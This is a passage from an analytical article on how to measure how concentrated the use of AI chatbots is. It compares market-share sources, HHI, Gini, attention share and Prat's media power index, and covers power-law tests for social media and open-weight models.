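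Survey figures are easier to interpret in this respect. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports the percentage of American adults who said in February that they ever use each product: 44% for ChatGPT, 24% for Gemini, 17% for Copilot, 14% for Meta AI, 8% for Grok, 6% for Claude and 3% for Character.ai. These figures measure reach and add up to 116%, so dividing by that total turns ChatGPT's reach of 44% into a share of 38%.

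The overlap in users is greatest for small products. OECD.AI's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* counted each visitor only once across the websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in 37 countries. It left out other chatbots because their users almost always visit one of these three as well. By this measure, 28% of the population in the average country used a chatbot website in January 2026, up from 18% a year earlier. For influence, overlap matters more than market share, because a small chatbot whose users all consult ChatGPT too gives them a second opinion without taking them out of ChatGPT's audience.

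Finally, each estimate covers a different list of services. Momentic leaves out companion apps, the main Chinese assistants (including Doubao, Ernie and Qwen), and assistants without their own website, such as Meta AI inside Meta's apps. Graphite covers six services and also leaves out Meta AI. Yet Apptopia ranked Meta AI as the second most used chatbot app in the United States in August 2026, with 17.7% of daily users, compared with 17.2% for Gemini and 14.4% for Claude. Apptopia warns that this ranking covers only mobile apps and that people can reach Gemini in several other ways.

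Adding a missing service to the count lowers the share of every other service. If the services that Graphite left out had a quarter as many sessions as the six it counted, ChatGPT's share would fall from 81% to 65% (81 / 1.25).

### Chatbots alone, or everything people consult

A share of chatbot use measures how people divide their questions among chatbots. Measuring how much of what they learn comes from any one chatbot requires a denominator that also includes other sources, and search engines are the easiest to add.

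ChatGPT's share is much smaller when search engines are counted alongside chatbots. Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had 89% of chatbot sessions in the last quarter of 2025. To compare chatbots with search, it removed the sessions in which people were not looking for information, which it estimated at 48%, and added visits to search engines. ChatGPT had 20% of the combined total, and Google, including Gemini, had 71%. In the United States, ChatGPT had 12% and Google had 75%.

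Graphite calls its adjusted chatbot figures an upper bound, because many questions people ask chatbots, such as how to handle a difficult talk with a manager, may never have gone to a search engine. Its author, who runs an agency that helps clients appear in search results and AI answers, also states that he has a financial interest in both search and AI looking large. But the comparison could also understate AI use, because it treats visits to Google as not involving AI, which is increasingly false.

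Google now places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the results of many searches, and also offers a more conversational AI Mode. Alphabet's chief executive described the two as parts of one search experience (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that AI Overviews appear on more than 43% of searches in the United States. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, also drawing on Similarweb, reports nearly four in ten. None of the chatbot shares above include these answers.

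A rough calculation for the United States suggests that the omission is large. Graphite counts 5.4 billion chatbot sessions a month, or 34% of the number of search engine visits, which implies 15.9 billion search visits. Google has 87% of those, or 13.8 billion. If 43% of them displayed an AI Overview, Google would have shown an AI-written answer 5.9 billion times, more than the total number of chatbot sessions. Including these would cut ChatGPT's share from 86% to about 41% and make Google the largest supplier of AI answers in the country.

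This is only an illustration, because the two sources cover different months, one visit to Google can include several searches, and one chatbot session can include several answers. People may also scroll past an Overview without reading it, while someone who asks ChatGPT a question presumably reads at least part of the reply. But the errors would have to be very large, and all in the same direction, to make AI Overviews negligible, so any claim about which company produces most of the AI answers people see needs to include them.

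Search is only one alternative to a chatbot, and people can use both. The Next Web reports that 95% of ChatGPT's users also use Google.

### News and advice have different denominators

The competition chatbots face is best documented for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on an annual survey of dozens of markets, found that 10% of people used a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier. Social media and search engines tend to have larger news audiences, and only 1% of people called AI their main source of news.

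If everyone who gets news from chatbots used the same one, such as ChatGPT, it would still bring news to only one person in ten each week. Its share of all news exposure would probably be much lower, because people who use chatbots for news also tend to use other sources heavily. Chatbot use for news was 18% among the most intensive news consumers and 7% among those who get news once a day. It was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, so a national average can hide groups for whom chatbots matter more.

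The survey asked only about standalone chatbots. Including AI Overviews would raise the figure for news by an unknown amount. The 43% rate for all searches is a poor guide to that amount because Google turns the summaries off for certain news queries, especially those about breaking stories.

People also use news differently in a chatbot than in a feed. Among people who get news from chatbots, the most common use was asking a follow-up question (42%). About a third used chatbots to get the latest news (35%), to summarise it (34%) or to judge whether a source was reliable (33%). Some of these people had already seen the story elsewhere. Someone who reads a story in a newspaper and then asks a chatbot about it has been exposed to it twice, so it would be a mistake to count the chatbot exposure as replacing the newspaper one.

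An AI system's share can also be measured by the clicks it sends to other websites. ChatGPT accounted for roughly 84% of the visits that AI products sent to other sites, according to figures Search Engine Land published in December 2025. Perplexity, an AI search service, accounted for 8.9% and Gemini for 4.5%. Perplexity had only about 2% of chatbot website visits at the time, so it sent out far more readers than its size would suggest. Click counts are useful to publishers but leave out everyone who reads an answer without following a link. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 4% of people in 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the news source, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. Most of that gap exists because only 9% used chatbots for news at all.

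News is a small part of what people bring to chatbots. The most detailed evidence is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and Harvard researchers of about a million messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025, which Graphite summarises. The study sorted messages by purpose:

- **Asking** (51.6%): the user wants information or advice, such as last year's inflation rate or what to look for in a health plan.
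- **Doing** (34.6%): the user wants ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email or a piece of code.
- **Expressing** (13.8%): the user wants neither.

Asking is the most relevant category for influence on beliefs and decisions, but it makes up only about half of the total. A drafted email can affect what its recipients think, but drafting one differs from answering a question about a medicine. Graphite assumed that ChatGPT's proportions apply to every chatbot. This assumption is doubtful, because the OECD.AI team found that Claude's users are more likely than ChatGPT's to visit sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, where programmers share code and solve problems. If 52% of ChatGPT's visits but only 30% of Claude's were for asking, counting only those visits would increase ChatGPT's October web lead over Claude from about 5 to 1 to more than 8 to 1.

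The asking category mixes facts with advice, and advice has no equivalent of the Reuters Institute's survey question. People take advice from doctors, relatives, colleagues and friends, and no traffic panel records those conversations. A chatbot with a tiny share of a country's news could have a substantial share of its advice on diets or job applications. A single figure for "information" would average the two shares and hide the difference, so it is better to calculate a share for each subject and leave a gap where the denominator is unknown.

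### Reading a published market share

1. Find the event and the period. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports a monthly figure for Google's app. A weekly count leaves out people who come less often, so putting the two side by side understates ChatGPT's lead.
2. Check whether the count covers websites, apps or both, and whether it includes assistants inside other products.
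3. Read the list of services. Among the seven in Momentic's table, DeepSeek has 73% of website visits in China, but only because the table omits larger Chinese assistants.
4. Add up the percentages. A total well above 100% means that they are reach figures. If they come to 100% and the event is a user, people who use several systems probably count several times.
5. Look for the country. In September 2026 ChatGPT had 68% of chatbot website visits in the United Kingdom, while in Italy Gemini led by 45% to 44%.
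6. Ask whether the denominator fits the claim. A share of chatbot sessions can support a statement about competition between chatbots, but a statement about where people get their news or advice needs a total that includes the alternatives.
7. See who made the estimate and what they sell. Many of these figures come from firms that sell traffic data or marketing services, and the companies' own user counts follow definitions that each company sets for itself.

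## Choosing an index that works for a handful of systems

In May 2026, ChatGPT had 46.4% of chatbot users, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, according to Sensor Tower estimates reported by Tech Newsday. The other 15.6% used smaller systems, and the calculations below assume there were four of these with 3.9% each. Some of the measures used for social media feeds don't work with only seven units instead of millions.

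### Why the Gini coefficient and the top 1% share fail

To calculate a Gini coefficient from a list of n percentage shares, sort them from smallest to largest, multiply each share by its position in the list, and add up the results:

G = 2 × Σ (position × share) / (100 × n) − (n + 1) / n

For the seven chatbots the sum is 581.5, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.52.

Now suppose an analyst adds 93 chatbots that nobody uses, perhaps from an app store's listings. The coefficient rises to 0.97, although nothing has changed for users. Counting accounts without an audience makes some sense on a social platform, because the people behind them posted something that nobody saw. But an unused chatbot doesn't affect where people get their answers, and an analyst could add as many as they liked.

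Leaving out the unused systems doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the four small chatbots close and their users move to the three large ones in proportion to their size. The shares become 55%, 33% and 12%. People have fewer systems to choose from and the largest has a bigger share, yet the Gini coefficient falls from 0.52 to 0.29 because the remaining three are closer in size than the original seven were. With only two systems, each with half the users, the coefficient would be 0, the same as for a million equal accounts.

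Lazovich and colleagues counted this last property as an advantage, since the number of people on Twitter fluctuates and the company might want to compare groups of different sizes. But the number of AI systems is a large part of what an index of concentration should measure.

The top 1% share was already awkward with five sources, and it is no better with seven. One percent of seven systems is 0.07 of a system, and rounding that up to one gives ChatGPT's share. If the analyst's list had 200 names, the top 1% would be two systems with a combined share of 74.1%.

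### What the HHI needs to know

The HHI for the same seven shares is

46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² + (4 × 3.9²) = 3,087

so the effective number is 3.2. Adding 93 unused chatbots adds 93 zeros and leaves both figures unchanged. If the four small systems close, the HHI rises to about 4,250 and the effective number falls to 2.4, which is the right direction.

The HHI behaves better because it combines the number of systems with how unequal they are. If V is the standard deviation of the shares divided by their mean, then

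HHI = (10,000 / n) × (1 + V²)

Seven equal systems would have an HHI of 1,429, and the inequality among the actual shares multiplies this by 2.16. Adding unused systems raises both n and V, but the two effects cancel, so the HHI stays the same.

The HHI also requires little information about small systems. The assumption of four chatbots with 3.9% each was arbitrary, but it hardly affects the HHI, which would be 3,026 if thousands of tiny systems shared the 15.6% and 3,161 if that share were as concentrated as possible without any system overtaking Claude. The Gini coefficient is much more sensitive to this assumption. Dividing the 15.6% among fifty systems instead of four raises it from 0.52 to 0.80.

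Errors in the leader's share matter far more. If ChatGPT's true share were five points higher, its contribution to the HHI would rise by almost 490. The leader's share alone therefore gives a useful minimum for the HHI. If ChatGPT has more than 81% of sessions, as Graphite estimates, the HHI is at least 81², or 6,561, and the effective number of systems is at most about 1.5, whatever the shares of its rivals.

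The ranges below cover every way of dividing the unreported remainder that fits the published figures. The figures for website visits come from Momentic, and those for referrals (clicks from a chatbot to another site) come from the research firm Statcounter, as reported in TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at all time low*.

| What the estimate counts | Month in 2026 | ChatGPT's share | HHI | Effective number |
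|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users, websites and apps | May | 46.4% | 3,030–3,160 | 3.2–3.3 |
| Website visits | October | 56.6% | 3,960–4,000 | 2.5 |
| Referrals to other sites | April | 76.9% | 5,990–6,090 | 1.6–1.7 |
| Website and app sessions | September | 81% | 6,630–6,740 | 1.5 |

The uncertainty within each row is far smaller than the differences between rows, so anyone who reports an effective number of chatbots needs to say what they counted.

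Comparisons over time are safer if they count the same event throughout. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's market share falls to 68 percent as Gemini closes in* gives Similarweb's shares of website visits for December 2024 and December 2025. The effective number rose from about 1.3 in December 2024, when ChatGPT had 87.2% of visits, to 2.0 a year later. It was probably slightly above 2.5 in May 2026, when Similarweb put ChatGPT at roughly 53% and Gemini at 27–28%, and it was 2.5 in October.

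A concentration ratio, the combined share of the largest few firms, is simpler but discards too much information here. Huang's figure of nearly 90% of app time for three assistants is consistent with an HHI of about 2,700 if the three have equal shares and about 6,450 if one of them has 80%. The four-firm ratio that economists often use is worse, since even seven equal systems would have a ratio of 57%.

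The HHI does not show which system has the largest share. Adding Google's AI Overviews to the rough American count, for example, lowers the HHI from at least 7,396 to about 4,400 but also moves the lead from ChatGPT to Google. An HHI should therefore always appear with the shares used to calculate it.

### A comparison with online news

HHI figures for news websites provide a comparison for the chatbot numbers. Matter and Widmer (2026), in *Who Owns the Online Media?*, studied 4,578 news sites in the United States, Canada and eight European countries, choosing sites where at least a quarter of the stories covered politics. They calculated each site's share from its unique visitors, averaged over 2018 to 2020.

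Converted to the 0–10,000 scale, the HHI for news sites was 200 in the United States, equivalent to 50 equal-sized sites. It was 2,000 in the United Kingdom and 2,600 in Poland, the highest of the ten countries. Chatbots, with an HHI of about 3,090 by users, are more concentrated than news sites were in any of these countries. The comparison is loose because the chatbot figure is worldwide and several years more recent.

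When Matter and Widmer measured the concentration of news sites by page views instead of visitors, the British HHI rose from 2,000 to 3,500, which suggests that visitors to the biggest sites also read more pages there. In most other countries the HHI changed little. Chatbots resemble the British case because ChatGPT has the most users and they return most often. For political questions, Matter and Widmer prefer to count visitors because each one is a potential voter, however many pages they read.

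They also calculated the index for the sites' direct owners and for the ultimate owners at the end of each chain of shareholdings. In Poland the HHI was 2,600 for sites, 3,500 for direct owners and 1,600 for ultimate owners. The figure for ultimate owners is lower because a large media company may have dozens of shareholders, and the calculation divides the company's audience among them.

The figure for direct owners is probably the most informative about content. Matter and Widmer measured the similarity of two outlets' coverage on a scale from 0, for no events in common, to 1, for exactly the same events. Pairs with the same direct owner averaged 0.42 and other pairs 0.04. Among pairs whose ownership changed between 2020 and 2023, similarity was 0.33 higher when one company owned both. Excluding a restructuring of 102 American local outlets reduces this difference to 0.18. Overlap among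 ultimate owners was much more weakly associated with similar coverage.

This is a reason to calculate the HHI for AI by company as well as by product. Dividing Gemini's users among Alphabet's shareholders would make the market look far less concentrated, even though one company would still run Gemini.

### Similar reach, very different shares

A leading social-media account can reach as large a part of its audience as a leading chatbot but have a much smaller share of all the links between people and sources. In the algorithmic feeds that Efstratiou and colleagues analysed, Elon Musk's account reached 48% of the 376 participants but had only about 1% of the 17,700 links between participants and accounts. ChatGPT reached 44% of American adults in the Pew survey and had 38% of all the chatbot uses that respondents named.

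The difference comes from how many sources each person has:

share = reach / average number of sources per person

The algorithmic feeds contained an average of 47 accounts per participant, and 48% divided by 47 is about 1%. Pew's respondents used an average of only 1.16 chatbots, counting people who used none.

Both calculations count a source once per person, so neither measures impressions or answers. Musk's share of impressions could be higher or lower than 1%, depending on how often his posts appeared in each feed compared with other accounts' posts. Sensor Tower's monthly users also count a source once per person, as links do, but sessions do not.

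The effective numbers differ even more. Efstratiou and colleagues list the ten accounts with the widest reach in the algorithmic feed, and no other account reached more than 34 participants. These figures imply an effective number of between about 1,250 and 4,000 accounts, compared with 3.2 chatbots. By this measure, the feed is hundreds of times less concentrated than the chatbots, even though it has one exceptionally prominent account.

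This affects what happens when a leading source is wrong. A participant who saw a false claim from Musk had an average of 46 other accounts in the same feed, and some of them might have contradicted it. Someone who gets a false answer from ChatGPT may use no other chatbot, though they may well check a search engine or ask a friend.

### Attention share

Market shares and the HHI don't show whether the same people use several systems. If a million people use both ChatGPT and Gemini, the totals are the same as if one million people used only ChatGPT and another million used only Gemini. But in the second case, every user depends on a single system.

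In *Media Power* (2015), the economist Andrea Prat developed a measure for this problem in the news media. If a voter follows four news sources, each has a quarter of that voter's attention. A source's attention share is the average of these fractions across all voters, counting zero for voters who don't follow it. For a company that owns several sources, the fraction is the proportion of a voter's sources that the company owns.

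Take three people. The first uses only ChatGPT, the second uses only Claude, and the third uses both ChatGPT and Gemini.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Share of all uses | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| First person's attention | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Second person's attention | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Third person's attention | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Attention share | 50% | 33% | 17% |

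Claude and Gemini each have one user, so they have the same reach and market share. Claude's attention share is twice as large because its user has no other system.

A source can reach more people than another and still have a smaller attention share. In Prat's example of ten voter groups and seven outlets, a news website reaches 50% of voters and a television channel reaches 30%. The website's attention share is 15% and the channel's is 25%, because most of the website's readers follow several other sources and most of the channel's viewers follow nothing else.

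Starting from individuals also makes it easier to combine different media. In 2003 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed an index that gave each medium a fixed weight, such as 33.8% for broadcast television and 20.2% for newspapers, and treated all outlets within a medium as equal. An appellate court struck it down for "irrational assumptions and inconsistencies". Attention share doesn't need these weights, because each person's list of sources determines how much each source counts. An analyst could add chatbots and search engines to the list without first deciding how important they are in general.

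The calculation assumes that people divide their attention equally among their sources, which is doubtful for chatbots. If the third person in the example asks ChatGPT nine questions for every one they ask Gemini, weighting by questions raises ChatGPT's attention share from 50% to 63% and cuts Gemini's from 17% to 3%. Prat suggests weighting by the time people spend on each source, if surveys record it.

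### From attention to power over an election

Prat defines a media organisation's power as its ability to get voters to elect a candidate they would have rejected if reporting had been unbiased. *Where do people get their news?* (Kennedy and Prat, 2019) gives a short derivation.

Suppose candidate B would win a fraction s of the vote if all reporting were unbiased. An organisation with attention share a then puts all its effort into helping candidate A. In the worst case it wins over a fraction a of the electorate, so B's vote falls to (1 − a) × s. The organisation can force a tie if this equals one half, which means s = 1 / (2 × (1 − a)). B's lead over A would have been s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1. Substituting for s gives the power index:

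power = a / (1 − a)

The index is the largest lead that the organisation could erase, and it cannot exceed 1. An attention share of one third gives an index of 0.5, enough to turn a 75–25 result into a tie. A share of one half gives an index of 1, enough to overcome any lead.

These figures are upper bounds. They pessimistically assume that the owner cares only about the election, not profit or reputation, and that voters don't notice the bias, don't switch to another source, and remember only one news item each. Prat also considers voters who remember more. If memory varies between groups in whatever way most helps the owner, the website in his illustration becomes more powerful than the television channel (0.50 against 0.43). In American survey data from 2012, however, the ranking of media companies was almost the same under either assumption about memory.

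Kennedy and Prat relax the assumption that everyone is naive. If only a fraction ν of voters take the news at face value, the index becomes νa / (1 − νa). Nobody knows ν well. Prat calculated that one estimate of Fox News's effect on the 2000 presidential election implies that 8.5% of voters are naive, while another study of the channel implies more than 80%. The index is therefore better for ranking organisations than for predicting how many votes one of them could change.

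Prat's results show that power can be concentrated even when the HHI is low. The HHI was 545 for American radio, 253 for television stations and 191 for daily newspapers. Yet News Corp, which owned Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal*, had a power index of 0.22 in 2012 under the simple formula, because many voters followed only a few sources. The published version, Prat (2018), presents the power index as a tool for assessing media mergers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* proposes a merger review based on attention share.

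Chatbots may show the opposite mismatch for news, with a high HHI but little power. The Reuters Institute reports that 10% of people use a chatbot for news each week. Even if all of them got their news only from ChatGPT, its attention share for news would be 10% and its power index 0.11. If each of them also followed four other sources, a number invented for this example, its attention share would be 2% and its power index 0.02.

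Kennedy and Prat calculated attention shares from a 2017 survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries. The leading organisation had about 12% in the average country, and the BBC had 34% in the United Kingdom. ChatGPT's maximum of 10% would be close to the average national leader's share, but its actual share is probably much lower. These calculations do not cover AI Overviews, or health and personal advice, where people may consult fewer sources.

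### Can market shares stand in for attention shares?

Attention shares require data on individuals, while most published figures are totals for each product. Matter and Widmer tested how closely attention shares agree with such totals for American news sites. They could not see which sites each person visited, so they used the outlets each person followed on Twitter instead. This has some justification, since an outlet's number of followers correlated with its web audience at 0.91.

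They drew a random sample of 6,475 American Twitter users who followed at least one outlet and calculated each outlet's attention share from their lists. The correlation between these attention shares and market shares based on visitors was 0.69. It rose to 0.81 without very small outlets and fell to 0.64 without the five strongest outliers. These included National Public Radio and One America News Network, which had far more attention on Twitter than expected from their web traffic.

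A correlation of 0.69 means market shares account for about half of the variation in attention shares. That is good enough for a broad picture of thousands of outlets, but the estimate for any one outlet could be far off. Following an account is also an imperfect sign of reading the outlet, and Twitter users are not typical of the public.

With a handful of systems, a high correlation is even less reassuring, because one dominant system is enough to produce it, whatever happens among the others. In the example with three people, the correlation between market share and attention share is 0.87, yet the market shares give no indication that Claude has twice Gemini's attention.

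### Which index to report

The best choice depends on the question.

| Question | Index | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| How concentrated is the use of chatbots? | HHI and effective number, with the leading shares | Effective number of 3.2 by users and 1.5 by sessions |
| How many people could an error in one system affect? | Reach | ChatGPT: 44% of American adults |
| How much do people depend on one system? | Attention share | Unknown; at most about 10% for weekly news use of standalone chatbots |
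| How large a lead could one system erase in an election, at worst? | Power index | Unknown; at most about 0.11 on the same basis |
| How uneven is exposure among millions of accounts? | Top 1% share | More than 70% on Twitter in 2021 |

The effective number is the best single figure for describing the chatbot market in general, because it is easy to picture and unused systems do not affect it. Analysts should report it separately for users and sessions, and by company as well as by product. The Gini coefficient and the top 1% share remain useful when there are many units, such as the websites that AI answers cite.

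Attention share is the better starting point for a claim about influence, and the data would not be difficult to collect. The survey behind Kennedy and Prat's work asked people which news sources they had used in the past week. A similar question that lists AI systems by name alongside newspapers, broadcasters, search engines and social media would be enough to calculate attention shares for news. Asking how often people used each source would also remove the need to assume that they gave each one equal attention. Health and personal advice would need their own versions of the question, with doctors, friends and relatives on the list.

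## Testing for a power law and for what produces it

The HHI measures how concentrated attention is at one moment, whatever the cause. Researchers looking for the cause often start with the shape of the whole distribution, because some simple growth processes generate a power law. Finding a power law is weak evidence that such a process is at work.

### How to test for a power law

A power law looks like a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and many researchers have taken a straight line as proof of one. Clauset and colleagues showed that this method is unreliable, using 10,000 whole numbers generated from a power law with an exponent (α) of 2.5. Fitting a line to the histogram gave an exponent of 1.5, and the usual error estimate did not reveal the mistake. Plots of 100 numbers drawn from quite different distributions also looked roughly straight. Clauset and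 colleagues propose three steps instead.

1. Fit the tail. For a given minimum m, the exponent that makes the data most likely is α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x / m), where the sum runs over the n values that are at least m. The analyst tries different minimums and keeps the one with the smallest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative curves, measured where they are furthest apart.
2. Check that the fit is plausible. A computer generates a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted power law and fits each one in the same way. The p-value is the proportion with a larger gap than the real data. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less, so a high p-value is good news for it here.
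3. Compare it with rivals. The analyst calculates how likely the data are under the power law and under another distribution, then tests whether the difference could be due to chance.

Two common alternatives to a power law are the exponential distribution, in which large values quickly become very rare, and the lognormal, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. A lognormal arises when many independent random factors multiply, for example if an account's audience grows or shrinks by a random percentage each month.

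The steps need a lot of data. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 values in the tail to estimate the exponent reliably and about 1,000 to estimate the minimum reliably. With 100 values or fewer, their plausibility check could not distinguish a power law from a lognormal or an exponential.

Even with large data sets, researchers often can't tell whether a quantity follows a power law. Clauset and colleagues tested 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow one, and 17 passed the plausibility check. But they could rule out a lognormal for only one of the 24, the sizes of files sent over the web, and the power law failed the check there too. The data set most like feed exposure recorded how often America Online customers visited each of 119,724 websites in one day. The power law failed the check for these visits, and a lognormal fitted significantly better.

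This hardly matters for measuring concentration, because the two curves nearly coincide over the range of most data. It matters more for predicting how large the next giant account could become, because the curves can diverge at values far above the largest one observed.

### What the tests show for social media

In *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, Giulio Pecile and colleagues examined eight collections of posts from X, YouTube and Gab, a lightly moderated platform. They split each collection into five-day windows and scored each user by the median number of likes, replies or reposts on that user's posts, so that a single viral post had little effect. They fitted a power law and an exponential, and the power law was closer to the data in nearly every case.

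Fitting the data better than an exponential is weak evidence for a power law, because an exponential allows hardly any very large values. If the power law's distance from the data were 0.2 and the exponential's 0.8, the ratio would be 0.25, even if a lognormal fit better than both, with a distance of 0.1. Pecile and colleagues did not test a lognormal, so their result supports a heavy tail but not a power law in particular.

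A power law can fit data far better than an exponential but barely better than a lognormal. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) reports such a result for the sizes of cascades among the AI agents on Moltbook. The log-likelihood ratio favoured the power law by 6,109.6 over an exponential but by 0.22 over a lognormal, so the data were only 1.25 times as likely under the power law as under the lognormal.

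Some social-media data clearly favour a power law. *Debunking in a World of Tribes* (2015) covers likes, comments and shares on posts from Facebook pages about science and conspiracy theories. In all six comparisons, the power law fitted the tail better than a lognormal, by margins too large to be due to chance.

Inequality was broadly stable in these collections, but likes became significantly more concentrated in three of the four X collections and less concentrated among YouTube channels that cover current events.

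### Where AI data could support a fit

Seven chatbots are far too few to test for a power law. The Decoder lists ChatGPT at 61.7% of website visits in February 2026, Gemini at 24.4%, Grok at 3.4%, Claude at 3.3%, DeepSeek at 3.2% and Copilot at 1.1%. Perplexity's share works out at about 1.8%. With Copilot's share as the minimum, the formula gives an exponent of 1.64, with a standard error of about 0.24. Leaving out Copilot and Perplexity raises the exponent to 1.98, even though nothing about ChatGPT or Gemini has changed, and no test could show which figure is better. The shares also aren't independent observations, since one chatbot's share can rise only if the combined share of the others falls.

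Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are numerous enough to test for a power law. Most are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. In *The AI Community Building the Future?*, Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024) counted 348,181 models there in October 2023 and found that 71% had no downloads, while 1% accounted for 99% of all downloads. In later data from *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025), 249 of 714,018 models, or 0.035%, accounted for 80% of downloads.

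Neither figure establishes a power law. A power law with an exponent of about 2.03 would give the top 0.035% of models 80% of downloads, but so would a lognormal in which the natural logarithm of downloads has a standard deviation of about 4.2.

In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) counted how many other models developers had built from each of 685,139 models on Hugging Face, for example by training it further. They fitted a power law to the models with at least five such descendants and found an exponent of 1.92. With an exponent below 2, the average has no fixed value and tends to keep rising as the sample grows. The fitted curve was never more than about 2 percentage points from the data. A gap of that size would be unremarkable if 1,000 models had at least five descendants, but with 10,000 it would be a reason to reject the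 power law. Wei and colleagues report the fit without comparing it with a lognormal.

A smaller study, *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026), examined the use of adapters, small add-ons that change the images a model generates. The top 5% of adapters accounted for 53.5% of 16,709 recorded uses. A power law with an exponent of 2.04 was plausible (p = 0.40) for the 154 most-used adapters but not for the whole distribution. With 154 values, a lognormal might well have been plausible too.

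Downloads are also a poor measure of exposure. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. They therefore counted at most one download per user per day, and for much of their analysis they included only downloads within a year of a model's creation. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.36 between downloads and likes across 66,909 models. A single download may serve one hobbyist or a company with a million customers, so a power law's good fit to downloads would be weak evidence of how many people read each model's answers.

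### Why a few accounts lead

The usual explanation is that popularity attracts more popularity. Zhu and Lerman (2015), in *Attention Inequality in Social Media*, tracked about 5,600 randomly chosen Twitter users, and the accounts those users followed, from March to October 2014. The top 20% of users had more than 96% of all followers. Users who were retweeted more often were more likely to gain followers, probably because each retweet showed their names to new people. Users with few followers were more likely to lose some. Followers became more concentrated over the period.

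Differences in effort cannot explain all of this. The Gini coefficient was 0.94 for followers but 0.59 for tweets posted. Talent is harder to exclude, because an account may gain both retweets and followers by being witty.

A simple model shows how popularity can produce a power law. Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025), in *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, suppose that each new view goes to a random creator with probability γ, and otherwise to creators in proportion to the attention they already have. The exponent is then

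α = 1 + 1 / (1 − γ)

If 10% of views are random, α is 2.11 and the top 1% of creators in the tail hold about 63% of the attention. If half are random, α is 3 and the top 1% hold 10%.

Strauss and colleagues compared this model with what creators earn on Patreon, a site where fans pay for subscriptions. They used earnings as a sign of the attention that creators attract on other platforms, and found exponents close to 2, with estimates of 1.80 for creators who used YouTube and 1.84 for those on Instagram. But the formula cannot give less than 2, even when γ is zero. Either something besides popularity adds to the inequality or the estimates are off, which is quite possible because many high earners hide their income and Strauss and colleagues had to estimate it.

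Ranking can make some posts more popular even when no post is better than any other. In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, Virginia Morini and colleagues simulated 30 days in which 1,000 users picked posts from their feeds at random. When feeds showed the newest posts first, the Gini coefficient for creators' exposure was 0.32. Ranking posts by the reactions and comments they already had raised it to 0.85, and about 70% of creators were never recommended to anyone. A post's popularity two hours after it appeared predicted its later exposure almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

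Not every algorithm had this effect. When the software recommended posts that users with similar histories had liked, the coefficient was only 0.26.

When the software ranked all posts by popularity, well-connected creators had no special advantage. When it reserved up to 60% of each feed for followed accounts and ranked those posts by popularity, the best-connected 5% of creators reached about 40 percentage points more of the users than they did with the newest posts first. Real platforms combine many more signals, so the size of these effects doesn't apply to X or TikTok.

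Human choices can have a similar effect. In the Music Lab experiment, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, more than 14,000 participants could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants chose without knowing what others had downloaded. The rest were split into eight separate "worlds" and saw the download counts from their own. Downloads were more unequal when people saw the counts, and different songs came first in different worlds. Zhu and Lerman cite the experiment to support the view that quality cannot explain inequality. The evidence for this is a little weaker than they suggest, because the best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, although luck decided much of the rest.

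### Why a few AI systems lead

The high cost of training probably explains why so few companies offer a leading chatbot, but not why ChatGPT has more users than Gemini, since Google can afford to train models too.

ChatGPT benefits from having become well known first. In Nolan (2026), *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, Tom Grant of Apptopia says that ChatGPT "built the category". He thinks the market could become like video streaming, with a few large services and room for others that differ from them. Google's advantage is that it has built Gemini into products people already use.

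The popularity mechanism is weaker for chatbots than for social media accounts. A repost shows an account to strangers, but only the person who asked ChatGPT a question sees the answer, unless they share it. Having friends who use ChatGPT doesn't make its answers better either. Popularity could still help a chatbot indirectly, through word of mouth or if the company uses customers' conversations to improve its models.

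Switching is also easy for an individual, and Apptopia found that one in five users of AI apps used more than one. It is harder for a business that has built its software around a model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) names earlier integration as a likely influence on developers' choice of open-weight model, but its data cover a single period, so they cannot show how long developers keep using a model.

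*State of AI* (2026) studied OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and found only a weak overall correlation between a model's price and its use. Expensive models from OpenAI and Anthropic had high usage, while some models that cost a few cents per million tokens (word fragments) had very little. Capability and visibility are both plausible reasons for this. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter data but decided against it because OpenRouter's customers are a limited group who disproportionately use models that are hard to get elsewhere.

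### Turnover as a test

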